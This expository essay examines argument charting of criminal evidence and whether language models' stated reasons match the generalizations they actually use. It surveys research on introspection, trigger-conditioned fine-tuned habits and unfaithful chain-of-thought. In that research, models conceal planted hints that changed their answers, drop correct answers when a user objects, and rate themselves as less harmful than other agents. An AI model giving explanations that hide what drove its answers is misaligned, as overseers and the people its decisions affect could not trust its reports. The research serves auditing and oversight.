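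Leclerc and colleagues think the charts made the reasoning clearer. They observed that judges normally listed items for and against guilt without connecting them. Charting made it easier to compare related items. For example, Caro said she had gone back into the guest's room to close a window, which investigators estimated would take 25 seconds. According to a summary of the camera footage, she was in the room for two minutes, but the detailed log suggested 18 seconds, which made her explanation plausible.

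The magistrates complained that French judges don't have time to chart their cases. Even simple cases could produce a list of more than 100 items, and the judges received about 607,000 criminal cases without a negotiated outcome in one year. Some magistrates also thought the researchers' chart of the Lambert case was biased. It had six main facts for the prosecution and three for the defense, two of which were marked as doubtful, yet a third of the magistrates considered him not guilty. One of the six prosecution facts was that Lambert "may have been present" at the attack. A magistrate objected that he was either present or not, and that if the prosecution couldn't prove he was, he should get the benefit of the doubt.

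The chart also had no place for gaps in the investigation, because the method starts from evidence in the file. The police never found the knife, and they didn't follow up a neighbor's report of someone leaving in a green car. These failures mattered to some of the magistrates.

### Whether students argue better

Most controlled trials have tested students who use software to draw the reasons for and against a claim. Van den Braak, van Oostendorp and colleagues reviewed trials of four such programs in *A critical review of argument visualization tools*. In the best-designed trial, researchers randomly assigned 60 students to use a program called Belvedere to organize information about an unsolved scientific problem in a table, a diagram or ordinary text. The students worked in pairs, took a multiple-choice test and wrote an essay. Those with tables did best, followed by those with diagrams,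 but none of the differences was statistically significant.

A trial with law students had a similar result. For a semester, 33 students used a program called Questmap for exercises on the admissibility of evidence, while 40 did the exercises by conventional means. On a final exam taken without the software, the Questmap students averaged 5.15 and the others 4.50. The difference was not significant. Even a much larger one would have been hard to attribute to the diagrams, because the students had chosen their own groups, and those with Questmap worked together while the others worked alone.

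The review found one significant advantage over a comparison group. In a trial with 20 undergraduates, those who used a program called Convince Me held beliefs that agreed better with the arguments they had drawn than those who used paper did. The program improved coherence, but a juror's beliefs can agree perfectly with her argument while she is wrong about how often innocent people run. Van den Braak and colleagues still thought it reasonable to assume that the programs help, because most results pointed in the same direction. This seems generous, since poorly matched groups could have produced some of those results.

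Better evidence came from a seminar at Princeton. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) followed 105 first-year students who spent 12 weeks diagramming arguments from philosophy papers. They did about five and a half hours of exercises a week and received detailed feedback. At the end they answered 2.6 more questions correctly on the logical reasoning part of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, than at the start. A comparison group of 56 students improved by 0.5 questions. The difference was 0.71 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores vary), which is large for a single course. A grader who didn't know who wrote each essay also gave higher marks to essays by 15 seminar students than to essays by 44 students from a lecture course on the same readings.

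The seminar probably improved the students' reasoning, but the diagrams may not have been the reason. Princeton's enrollment rules prevented random assignment, and the comparison group didn't take an equivalent course that taught argument analysis without diagrams. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the diagrams from that of the intensive teaching. They also report that in other recent studies, gains were three times smaller on the LSAT than on a popular test of critical thinking, so the size of the measured gain depends heavily on the test.

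### Whether people find more assumptions

None of these trials counted how many unstated generalizations people found with and without a diagram. The Princeton students practiced finding them, because their diagrams had dashed boxes for premises the text left implicit. The LSAT includes questions about unstated assumptions, but the published results combine them with the other questions.

Leclerc and colleagues provide good examples of assumptions on a chart. The police found hardly any text messages on Caro's phone and concluded that she had deleted them to hide her guilt. They had to assume that a 19-year-old sends a lot of messages, so some must have been deleted. They also had to assume that a suspect who deletes messages is concealing evidence of the crime, in this case the theft, although people delete messages for many other reasons. The Lambert chart includes a generalization similar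 to the one about Dan. A neighbor saw Lambert run upstairs at about one in the morning, and the chart includes the assumption that someone who does this soon after an attack is usually fleeing.

But the researchers charted both cases themselves, so these examples can't show that an ordinary judge would find more assumptions with a chart than with a careful list. Researchers could easily test this by giving two groups the same file and having only one group draw a chart. Both groups would then list every assumption the case depends on, and someone who doesn't know which group wrote which list would count the valid ones.

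### Whether people reach more accurate conclusions

Bayesian networks have the strongest results on accuracy. *Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) tested a program with which small teams build a network together and write a report. It randomly assigned 256 people either to one of 25 teams using the program or to work alone with ordinary office software. On three reasoning problems, the teams scored 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations higher than the individuals. Some of this advantage probably came from working in a team. But in an earlier experiment, reported in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (Cruz and colleagues, 2020), individuals who built networks with the program scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher than people who had only general training in probability.

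The researchers could check participants' answers to these problems by calculating the correct ones. A participant had to combine probabilities correctly, which people find very hard to do in their heads. A juror in Dan's case would first have to find out how often innocent people run from a shout, and the program can't supply that figure. If she enters 10 percent when the true figure is 40, she will get a precise but wrong answer.

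Intelligence analysts use a different method, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which the former CIA officer Richards Heuer developed. The analyst makes a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. She marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis and favors the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Each mark depends on a generalization about what to expect if the hypothesis is true, but the table has no place to write that generalization.

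*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared working analysts who had just learned this method with others who had not. The analysts judged which of four invented tribes a person belonged to, given figures for how common certain features were in each tribe. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful but slightly less accurate about the tribe. By contrast, the researchers cut the average error by 61 percent when they adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaged them across analysts.

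Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 analysts to use the method or not on a task of this kind. The trained analysts didn't follow all the steps, and there was mixed evidence on whether the method reduced confirmation bias (favoring evidence for what one already believes).

In a more encouraging experiment, pairs of people tried to solve a serial killer case. Half the pairs used a computer display designed to make their reasoning visible, and half used a standard one. The pairs with the special display found more of the important clues and were more likely to identify the killer. But they rated their display as less helpful for focusing their attention, developing hypotheses and working together than the other pairs rated the standard one.

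So users' opinions may be a poor guide to whether a diagram helps, and most of the evidence from professionals who investigate or judge crimes consists of opinions. Groenewald (2023), in *Reasoning in Criminal Intelligence Analysis through an Argumentation Theory-Based Framework*, had eight experienced police analysts try an argument-based method on a simulated robbery and asked for their views in a questionnaire. The French magistrates were the only people in any of these trials who decide criminal cases professionally, and nobody checked their verdicts against the truth. Researchers could check judges' verdicts by staging a theft, giving the judges the resulting statements and camera footage, and having half of them chart the evidence before deciding who did it.

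## Whether a stated generalization is the one that was used

A judge who charts a case writes down premises that would justify her verdict, but she may have reached the verdict some other way. Anderson allowed for this when he explained why he took Twining's word about a conversation. He said only that his conclusion might be justified by the premise that Twining's reports are almost always accurate. Perhaps he believes almost anyone who mentions an ordinary conversation. His explanation can't show which generalization he used, but his reactions to other people's reports could. If he accepts a stranger's word about a meeting just as readily, Twining's record had little influence on his conclusion.

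In a single case, the premise an argument needs can differ from the one the reasoner states, and both can differ from the pattern the reasoner's judgments follow. Suppose a language model reads 600 theft files and decides whether each suspect is probably guilty. Dan's file says that he "fled". The model answers that he is probably guilty and explains that innocent people rarely run from a theft. Across the files, it judges 75 percent of suspects probably guilty when the file says "fled", 30 percent when it says "ran", and 28 percent when the suspect stayed.

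| Kind | Generalization in Dan's case |
|---|---|
| Needed | People who run from the scene of a theft are usually the thieves. |
| Stated | Innocent people rarely run from the scene of a theft. |
| Operative | Suspects who "fled", according to the report, are usually guilty. |

The needed and stated premises sound alike, but the stated one can be true when the needed one is false. In the earlier figures for Dan's street, 800 thieves and 2,400 innocent people ran from 1,000 thefts. If 24,000 innocent people were nearby, only one in ten of them ran, so the stated premise is true. The needed premise is false, because the innocent runners outnumber the thieves three to one. An auditor could check both premises without noticing that the model's answers depend on which verb a police officer used. To show that they do, she would have to rule out that the files with "fled" simply contain stronger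 evidence, for instance by changing only that word.

### Many premises fit the same gap

An argument can usually be completed by more than one premise. The prosecutor could say that people who run from any crime are usually guilty of it, that people who run from street thefts are usually the thieves, or that 19-year-olds who run from a street at dusk just after a shout have usually stolen something there. Any of these would let him infer from Dan's running that Dan is probably guilty. The objection that people run from shootings because they are afraid weakens the broadest premise but not the other two.

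The premises can also differ in subject. To conclude that Huddleston knew the videocassettes were stolen, the government relied on his other dealings with the same supplier, which involved televisions and appliances. Anderson mentions in a footnote that Huddleston was a contractor by trade, and he writes a premise that uses this fact: someone who isn't a merchant, and who sells a large quantity of stolen goods cheaply for a person not in that business, probably knows they are stolen. This premise leads to the same conclusion without the other dealings.

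In "Enthymematic Arguments" (1985), the philosopher David Hitchcock proposed choosing the unstated premise by generalizing over whatever the evidence and the conclusion have in common. "Dan ran from the spot, so Dan probably took the phone" mentions Dan twice, so its unstated premise would be that anyone who ran from the spot probably took the phone. Hitchcock later argued that such arguments don't lack a premise, and that the generalization works as a rule permitting the step. Either way, a critic has to ask whether the generalization holds. Hitchcock's method depends on wording, since "Dan, who is 19, ran from the spot" produces a narrower generalization than "Dan ran from the spot".

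Refuting one premise therefore doesn't refute the argument. The auditor should write down several candidate premises and look for one that is both true and strong enough to support the conclusion. If she finds one, she still has to check that no narrower premise that fits the case supports the opposite conclusion, which is the reference class problem again.

### What people can report about their own reasons

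Psychologists have tested whether people's explanations match what influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, concluded that people often can't accurately report the causes of their judgments. They thought that people asked for a reason consult a theory they already hold about what would plausibly cause such a judgment, rather than finding the reason by looking inward, so their explanation is right when that theory happens to be right.

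In an experiment by Valins and Ray, people who were afraid of snakes watched slides while listening to what they believed were their own heartbeats. The beats sped up when a slide warned of an electric shock but never when a slide showed a snake. Afterward, these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who had heard the same sounds but didn't think they were heartbeats. The researchers supposed that the participants had inferred they weren't so afraid of snakes after all, but the participants' answers showed no sign of this when they were asked directly how frightened of snakes they were. In another experiment, people who wrote essays against their own opinions changed their minds, then reported that they had held the new opinion a week earlier.

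People did better in a more recent study. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes or movies that differed on nine attributes, such as size and traffic noise. The researchers estimated from the choices how much weight each person gave each attribute, then asked them what weights they thought they had used. The estimated and reported weights had an average correlation of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in one of movies. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match in pattern, and 0 means no linear relationship.) Many people had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

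Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accurate guesses about the weights. The people who had made the choices were more accurate, so they apparently knew something about their own reasons that an outsider couldn't infer. This counts against Nisbett and Wilson's claim that correct explanations are only theories that happen to be right. Morris and colleagues add that older studies of such choices assumed everyone weighs all the attributes, but only 40 percent of their own participants did.

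The two groups disagree less about when people's reports will be accurate. Nisbett and Wilson expected correct reports when the cause was noticeable and plausible, and every attribute in the newer experiments was both. A juror who convicts Dan partly because of his age has no list of attributes in front of her, and she may not think of his age as a reason.

### Whether a model has a general rule at all

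A model's judgments may follow a pattern without any single rule behind them. The model could have learned from crime reports that people who flee are guilty and from detective novels that a nervous witness is hiding something, along with thousands of other associations from other texts. Its judgments about people who flee might then look consistent only because many separate associations happen to lead to the same conclusion.

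On one view this doesn't matter, because a generalization about the model's judgments is correct if it predicts them, just as people can call a judge strict without knowing anything about her brain. The definition of an operative generalization follows this view. The opposing view is that a pattern built from local associations isn't a belief about runners and won't hold in unfamiliar cases. An auditor who has tested the model only on street thefts can't assume that it treats someone who rows away from a stolen boat the way it treats someone who runs.

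Unfamiliar cases are therefore a good test. Another is to correct the model on one kind of case and see whether its judgments about other kinds change. Suppose developers train it on records showing that most people who run from street thefts are innocent. If it had one rule about running from crimes, its judgments about burglaries and stolen boats should change too. If only its judgments about street thefts change, it probably had separate associations for different crimes.

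*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) offers some evidence that the rule a model states can be the one it used. In its experiments, a model classified objects according to a hidden rule and also stated the rule. The stated rules agreed closely with the model's classifications, and the paper's simplest explanation is that both came from a common representation. But the model was given labeled examples, so it could have derived its classifications and its stated rule from them separately. Most of what a model has learned about suspects comes from training, not from labeled examples in the prompt.

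A model's judgments alone may not show whether it used the generalization it states. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, compared models that made very similar choices and found that they had organized the rule differently internally. Only one of the two kinds could describe the rule accurately.

### Rules that researchers trained in

Normally nobody knows in advance which generalization a model uses, so nobody can check whether its explanation is right. Researchers get around this by choosing a rule and fine-tuning a model, which means training it further, on decisions that follow the rule but never state it. They then ask the model to describe how it decides.

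In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to have broad tendencies and found that the models could describe them. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained to make risky choices described their attitude to lotteries as "risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives another example from Betley and colleagues, a model trained on insecure code that could state, "The code I write is insecure."

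Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested more detailed rules. They invented 100 decision makers, each with one type of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos. Every option had five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight from −100 to +100. The decision maker picked the option with the higher score:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

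Here each *a* is the option's value on an attribute, put on a common scale, and each *w* is that attribute's weight. Suppose there are only two attributes, and Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area. A condo with values of 0.5 for ceiling height and 0.9 for floor area scores 40 − 36 = 4. One with values of 0.4 and 0.1 scores 32 − 4 = 28, so he chooses the smaller condo with the lower ceiling. Because the weights are random, a model can't guess them from what people usually like.

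The researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each decision maker. They then used new choices by the models to estimate how heavily the models weighted each attribute, and these estimates correlated with the trained weights at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, where the models couldn't see any of their own choices, the researchers asked them how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the ones in use at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

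A correlation of 0.54 is well above chance, but the reports account for only about 29 percent of the variation in the weights (0.54 squared). Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half the decision makers and tested them on the other half, where the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Accuracy also rose, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70, for 100 new decision makers for whom the models had learned no special weights. This result is the most useful to an auditor, who will usually be asking about habits that nobody instilled on purpose.

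A model can learn to follow a rule without learning to describe it. Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with the Qwen3 family of models, whose parameters are public. Partway through training, the choices of the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, correlated with the trained weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After three times as much training, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained it to report anything. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices, so an auditor would have done better to ignore those reports than to trust them.

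The questions in both experiments listed the five attributes. Auditors often don't know which features to ask about, and models do much worse when they have to supply the rule themselves. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to have habits such as always buying the cheapest home. They then asked open-ended questions, for instance whether the model had any unusual characteristics that appeared only with certain prompts. Qwen3 models of three sizes described the trained habit less than 10 percent of the time, and the larger models did no better. The open-ended questions probably explain much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it, because the habits and models also differ from those in the other experiments.

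The researchers improved this with an adapter, a small set of extra numbers added to a model. They trained one adapter on many models whose habits they knew, so that each model would describe its own habits. With the adapter, models described habits that were absent from its training 37.7 percent of the time at the smallest model size and 77.3 percent at the largest. However, building such an adapter requires a large collection of models with known habits.

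Models have more trouble describing behavior that depends on conditions. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites research in which self-description weakened when a trained behavior appeared only after a trigger. Beliefs about evidence often have conditions. For example, running is suspicious unless a bus is about to leave. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a single adapter of the simplest kind can produce self-description, but that the internal representations involved are domain-specific. A model that can describe its attitude to risk may therefore be poor at describing its attitude to witnesses.

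None of these experiments trained a model to hold a belief about evidence. Preferences for condos may be easier to report than beliefs about suspects, because there is no obviously correct preference for a model to state. By contrast, its training data includes many texts that give the respectable answer to how much a suspect's age should count, and the model could repeat that answer instead of reporting its own belief.

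### Habits that nobody trained in deliberately

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested habits that models already have. In nine sets of tests, they measured how often models did things such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, and asked the models to predict those rates. A model's predictions correlated with its behavior at 0.04 when it saw only a description of the situation, and at 0.24 when it saw the exact test questions.

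Asking the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" did slightly better, at 0.28, and averaging what other models predicted about themselves did better still, at 0.35. The models seem to have answered from a general theory of how AI systems behave, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do. They also gave lower rates of harmful behavior for themselves than for AI agents in general.

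The study included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose predictions about themselves weren't detectably better than those of smaller models. Models given their own results on some tests in a set scored 0.19 at predicting the rest, while an outside model given the same results scored 0.28. Morris and colleagues found that people, by contrast, understood their own choices better than observers did.

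Low correlations are weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge where models hardly differ. For example, nearly all models do worse on the same school and university subjects, so there is little specific to each model for it to report. But the models differed greatly in how they followed policies when working as agents, and their self-reports were poor there too.

Plunkett and colleagues got much better results, but they asked about weights they had just trained in, over a handful of named attributes. Blandfort and Pawar's task is closer to an auditor's. Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behavior. This improved narrow predictions but changed the behavior, so the predictions partly described how the models behaved before fine-tuning.

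A model can report accurately on itself without introspecting. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined an experiment in which models predicted a label that researchers had computed from the models' internal states. The label recorded whether a remembered fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, was stronger inside the model than a false claim in the prompt, such as that the capital was Rome. Llama 3 70B predicted the label correctly 46 percent of the time, while a simple classifier that received only the words "France" and "Rome" was correct 50 percent of the time. The source of a correct report matters to an auditor because a report that depends on the topic of the question could be wrong for a model with unusual habits, which is the kind she most needs to catch.

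### Reasoning text and hints

The explanations so far were answers to a direct question. A reasoning model also writes a chain of thought before its answer, and researchers can test whether this text mentions something that changed the answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

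A typical hint says that a Stanford professor, an expert in the subject, believes the answer is C. A model that switches to C behaves as if it accepted that experts are usually right about their subject. If its reasoning gives only a chemical argument for C, the premise it states is not the one that changed its answer.

Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and several kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7 percent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference to it.

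The kind of hint made more difference. Models acknowledged a hint 79.4 percent of the time when it was presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, but only 53.9 percent when it was presented as coming from the professor. When the hint was presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation, the figure was 35.5 percent.

These percentages depend heavily on the method used to measure them. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases and got 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 percent. The lowest figure came from using a language model to judge whether the reasoning treated the hint as a reason for the answer. The other methods relied more on whether the text mentioned the hint. For the professor hint, the language model's judgments gave 53.9 percent and the most lenient method gave 97.3 percent,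 so many models mentioned the professor but gave other reasons for their answer. The ranking of models also changed with the method, with Qwen3.5-27B first under one and seventh under another.

A reader who sees only the final answer learns far less than one who also sees the reasoning. By a rough keyword count, Young found an acknowledgment in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero.

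Some researchers think such tests make reasoning text look less faithful than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and warns that checking for mentions of it is misleading because a text may mention a hint that had no influence. According to *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), reasoning models are significantly more likely than other models to name the cues that influence them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that the text tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer. A model needs no written reasoning to choose C because a professor did, so hints may be an unusually hard case, and a long calculation about dates and payments would be a more favorable one.

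But researchers who plant hints can also miss problems, since they look only for the influence they added. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes unfaithful reasoning that researchers found without planting anything. Some models answered yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, so at least one of the two justifications had to be wrong.

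Reasoning text can influence an answer without appearing in a later explanation. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. The models normally included Einstein in more than 99 percent of their lists. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the reasoning, written as if by the model, about avoiding Einstein because pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. With plausible reasons like this one, the expected name appeared in 44 percent of DeepSeek-R1's lists, 14 percent of Qwen3-8B's and 7 percent of Qwen3-235B's.

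When the researchers asked why the name was missing, Qwen3-235B gave the inserted reason 70.9 percent of the time, DeepSeek-R1 35.3 percent and Qwen3-8B 14.2 percent. The rest of the time, the models gave other reasons, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. DeepSeek-R1's figure may be too low, because the researchers report a follow-up answer for every inserted reason and so may have counted the 44 percent of its lists that still had the name. If they did, its rate among the changed lists could be as high as 63 percent, while Qwen3-8B's couldn't rise much above 16 percent.

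### Which generalization an audit needs

An arbitrator who checks a draft award needs to know whether the evidence supports it. For the builder's claim that failed because of the site diary, she should identify the generalization the award needs and ask whether site managers in that trade usually write down the extra work they order. She doesn't need to know whether the model relied on that generalization, because a false one leaves the award unsupported even if the model described its reasoning perfectly, and a true one can support an award that the model reached for a bad reason.

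The stated generalization is useful to the builder who loses, because he can answer only the reasons he receives. Checking whether the model used those reasons requires comparing them with its judgments in other cases. *Position* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful if the model still follows the decision rule implied by its reasoning text when someone changes the facts described there as decisive.

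An arbitration association deciding whether to use the system for larger claims needs to predict how the system will judge future cases. To do this, the association needs to know the operative generalization, which it should estimate from many judgments, including some in the new kinds of case. The model's explanations may suggest patterns to look for, but they are poor evidence that a pattern is absent, because a system that consistently favored large contractors over small ones could still give a respectable premise in every award.

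## Having language models write out the missing premises

An arbitrator could chart the evidence to find which generalization a draft award relies on, but the French magistrates who tried charting said judges didn't have time for it. A language model can read the same file and list candidate premises in minutes. Researchers have tested systems on smaller versions of this task since 2018, but the first impressive score turned out not to show that the system could do the task.

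### Choosing between two warrants

In 2018 Ivan Habernal and colleagues published the argument reasoning comprehension task. A system reads a claim and a reason for it, then picks which of two warrants makes the reason support the claim. "Warrant" is Toulmin's word for the general statement that links a reason to a claim. The task supplies both warrants, so the system doesn't have to find one. *NLITrans at SemEval-2018 Task 12* (2018) describes this as a way to isolate the reasoning step.

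In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. If they all did, people would have no real choice, and Google would look like a harmful monopoly. Every wrong warrant in the task likewise makes the reason support the opposite claim.

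Guessing scores 50 percent, and people without training averaged 80 percent. In the original competition, only one system scored above 60 percent. Then BERT, an early language model from Google, reached 77 percent in its best run. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found this surprising because the task seems to require knowledge that nobody had supplied, such as how consumer choice relates to monopoly. When they retrained BERT on the warrants alone, without the claims or reasons, it still reached 71 percent. A person couldn't solve the Google item this way, since either sentence about search engines could be the right one.

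The wording of the warrants contained cues to the right answers. In 64 percent of the items, only one of the two warrants contained the word "not", and that warrant was the right one 61 percent of the time. Among the test items, that warrant was right only 52 percent of the time, so BERT must have picked up many other small cues as well.

Niven and Kao removed these cues by adding a mirror image of every item. In the mirror image of the Google item, the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the reason stays the same, and the right warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each warrant is now right in one version and wrong in the other, so its wording alone doesn't indicate the answer. BERT's best score fell to 53 percent and its average to 50.

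BERT was tiny by today's standards, so its failure is weak evidence of what current models can do. But a good score on a test like this doesn't show that a model has connected a premise to the evidence. A model might choose "people who run from thefts are often the thieves" because it sounds like the sort of sentence that is usually right. An auditor can check for this as Niven and Kao did, by removing the evidence or reversing the conclusion. If the model still picks the same premise, it wasn't using the argument.

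### Turning premises into logic

More recent systems write the premises themselves. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, combined a language model with a program that checks logic. (An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion.) Their system works in four steps:

1. The language model DeepSeek v3.2 reads a reason and a claim, and writes one, two or three short statements that lead from one to the other.
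2. A second program turns each sentence into a graph of who did what to whom, and then into a logical formula.
3. A third program compares phrases by meaning, so that "a tiger is walking" can count as "a tiger is moving".
4. A solver checks whether someone could accept the reason and the added statements but deny the claim without contradicting herself. If she couldn't, the claim follows.

Suppose someone sees a torn spiderweb and concludes that a large insect escaped from it recently. The conclusion follows if she adds the premise that torn webs result from trapped prey escaping, but not if she adds that wind tears spiderwebs.

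Feng and Hunter tried this on 250 arguments from the 2018 task. Without an added premise, the solver found that the claim followed in 27.6 percent of them. Adding the correct human-written warrant from the task raised this only to 29.2 percent, while adding three statements from DeepSeek raised it to 56 percent. On a set of very short stories with a missing middle, the three figures were 49.6, 52 and 71.6 percent.

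Surprisingly, the human warrants hardly helped. People may have left further gaps that they expected readers to fill, or the programs may fail to recognize many good arguments. DeepSeek also had an advantage, because its instructions told it to start from the reason and finish with the claim. A longer chain may bring the wording closer to the claim, which makes the solver's task easier even if the premises are bad, since the solver never checks whether they are true.

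The same instructions required DeepSeek to write another chain from the same reason, ending in a neutral or contradictory conclusion. An auditor can likewise have a model write one set of premises that leads from Dan's running to his guilt and another that leads to his innocence. The second set might bring up the frightened bystander if the jurors had overlooked him.

In a later paper, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026), Feng and Hunter told the model whether a reason supported or contradicted a claim, then had it write premises to make that relationship hold. The rest of the system had to sort 420 pairs of statements from short argumentative texts into support, contradiction and no relationship. A third of the pairs were unrelated, and guessing would score about 33 percent. The system scored 43 percent without added premises, 51 percent with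 one, and 55.5 percent with four.

The model already had the answer when it wrote the premises, so this improvement isn't evidence that the system can discover whether a reason supports a claim. The longer chains can also be worse arguments. In one pair, the claim is that landfills are a bad way to handle trash, and the reason is that they produce a lot of odor. As a single premise, the model wrote that odor is a negative environmental impact, which few people would dispute. Its longer chain began with the premise that odor indicates poor decomposition, then moved through harmful gases, air pollution and human health to inadequate waste management. Rotting waste smells even when it decomposes normally, so the longer chain starts with a doubtful premise that the short version didn't need, and each further step adds another claim to check.

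Feng and Bikakis (2026), in *Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty*, returned to the problem of choosing between two candidate premises. When they ran the earlier system on the 444 test items of the 2018 task, it couldn't separate the candidates in 87 percent of cases, because the claim followed from both or from neither. They replaced this yes-or-no check with a score they call logical resistance. The score rises if assuming the claim is true leads to conflicts in the solver, and falls if the premises already support parts of the claim. Their method averages the score over many ways of matching the phrases in the premises to those in the claim.

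The new logical method chose correctly in 51 percent of cases and tied in 7 percent. Counting each tie as half right gives 54 percent, barely better than chance. A standard language-inference model, which estimates whether one text supports another, chose correctly in 70 percent. Word cues may account for some of that result, because the test used the original items without Niven and Kao's mirror images. The logical method records every formula and match behind its choice, so a critic can follow how it got there. But because its choices are nearly random, the record isn't much help to an auditor, who for now would do better to read the candidate premises herself.

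### A benchmark modeled on Wigmore charts

All of these arguments are a few sentences long. In *A Law Reasoning Benchmark for LLM with Tree-Organized Structures*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could do something closer to charting a trial. They simplified the revised method of Anderson, Schum and Twining into a tree with evidence at the bottom, interim probanda above it and the ultimate probandum at the top. A link between evidence and an interim probandum can carry an "experience", their term for a generalization.

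A model reads the description of a criminal case and has three sub-tasks:

- **Facts:** It finds the interim probanda in the text and writes the ultimate probandum.
- **Evidence:** It picks out the sentences that contain evidence and links each one to the interim probanda it supports.
- **Experiences:** It decides whether a link needs a generalization and, if so, writes one.

The paper uses Edith Thompson's trial to illustrate the sub-task on experiences. The evidence is that she and Bywaters wrote to each other and went out together without her husband's knowledge, and the interim probandum is that she incited Bywaters to murder. One of the experiences that connect the evidence to this probandum is "older women tend to dominate".

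Shen and colleagues collected 453 cases from a Chinese website that publishes court judgments. The dataset contains 2,627 probanda, 14,578 items of evidence and 16,414 experiences, or about 36 experiences per case. (The paper's breakdown of the experiences adds up to 15,863.) They used 100 cases for testing.

They also built an agent, a program in which a language model plans its work and calls on tools until it judges the result good enough. The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Some tools extract evidence, link it to probanda and write experiences. Another looks up similar passages that people have already labeled. A further tool has the model criticize a draft as a lawyer, a police officer and a member of the public in turn, then make a decision as a judge.

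The researchers scored the evidence links by precision, the share of a model's links that are in the reference answer, and recall, the share of the reference links that the model found. The F score combines the two:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the agent, this is 2 × 10.38 × 40.73 / (10.38 + 40.73), or about 16.5. Each experience's score was based on how many words it shared, in the same order, with the reference answer.

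| System | Precision of links | Recall of links | F score for links | Word overlap of experiences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with GPT-4o-mini | 10.4 | 40.7 | 16.5 | 24.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 4.5 | 13.0 | 6.7 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o | 9.7 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.7 | 19.1 | 13.8 | 25.5 |

The tools helped GPT-4o-mini a great deal with links, but the agent still missed most of the links in the reference answers, and about nine out of ten links it drew weren't in them. Shen and colleagues report that all the models tended to link evidence to a probandum whether or not the evidence supported it. This would be a serious problem in a chart. If a model links the color of Dan's shoes to his guilt, it may also write a generalization to justify the link, and the critic then has to examine a premise that no argument needs.

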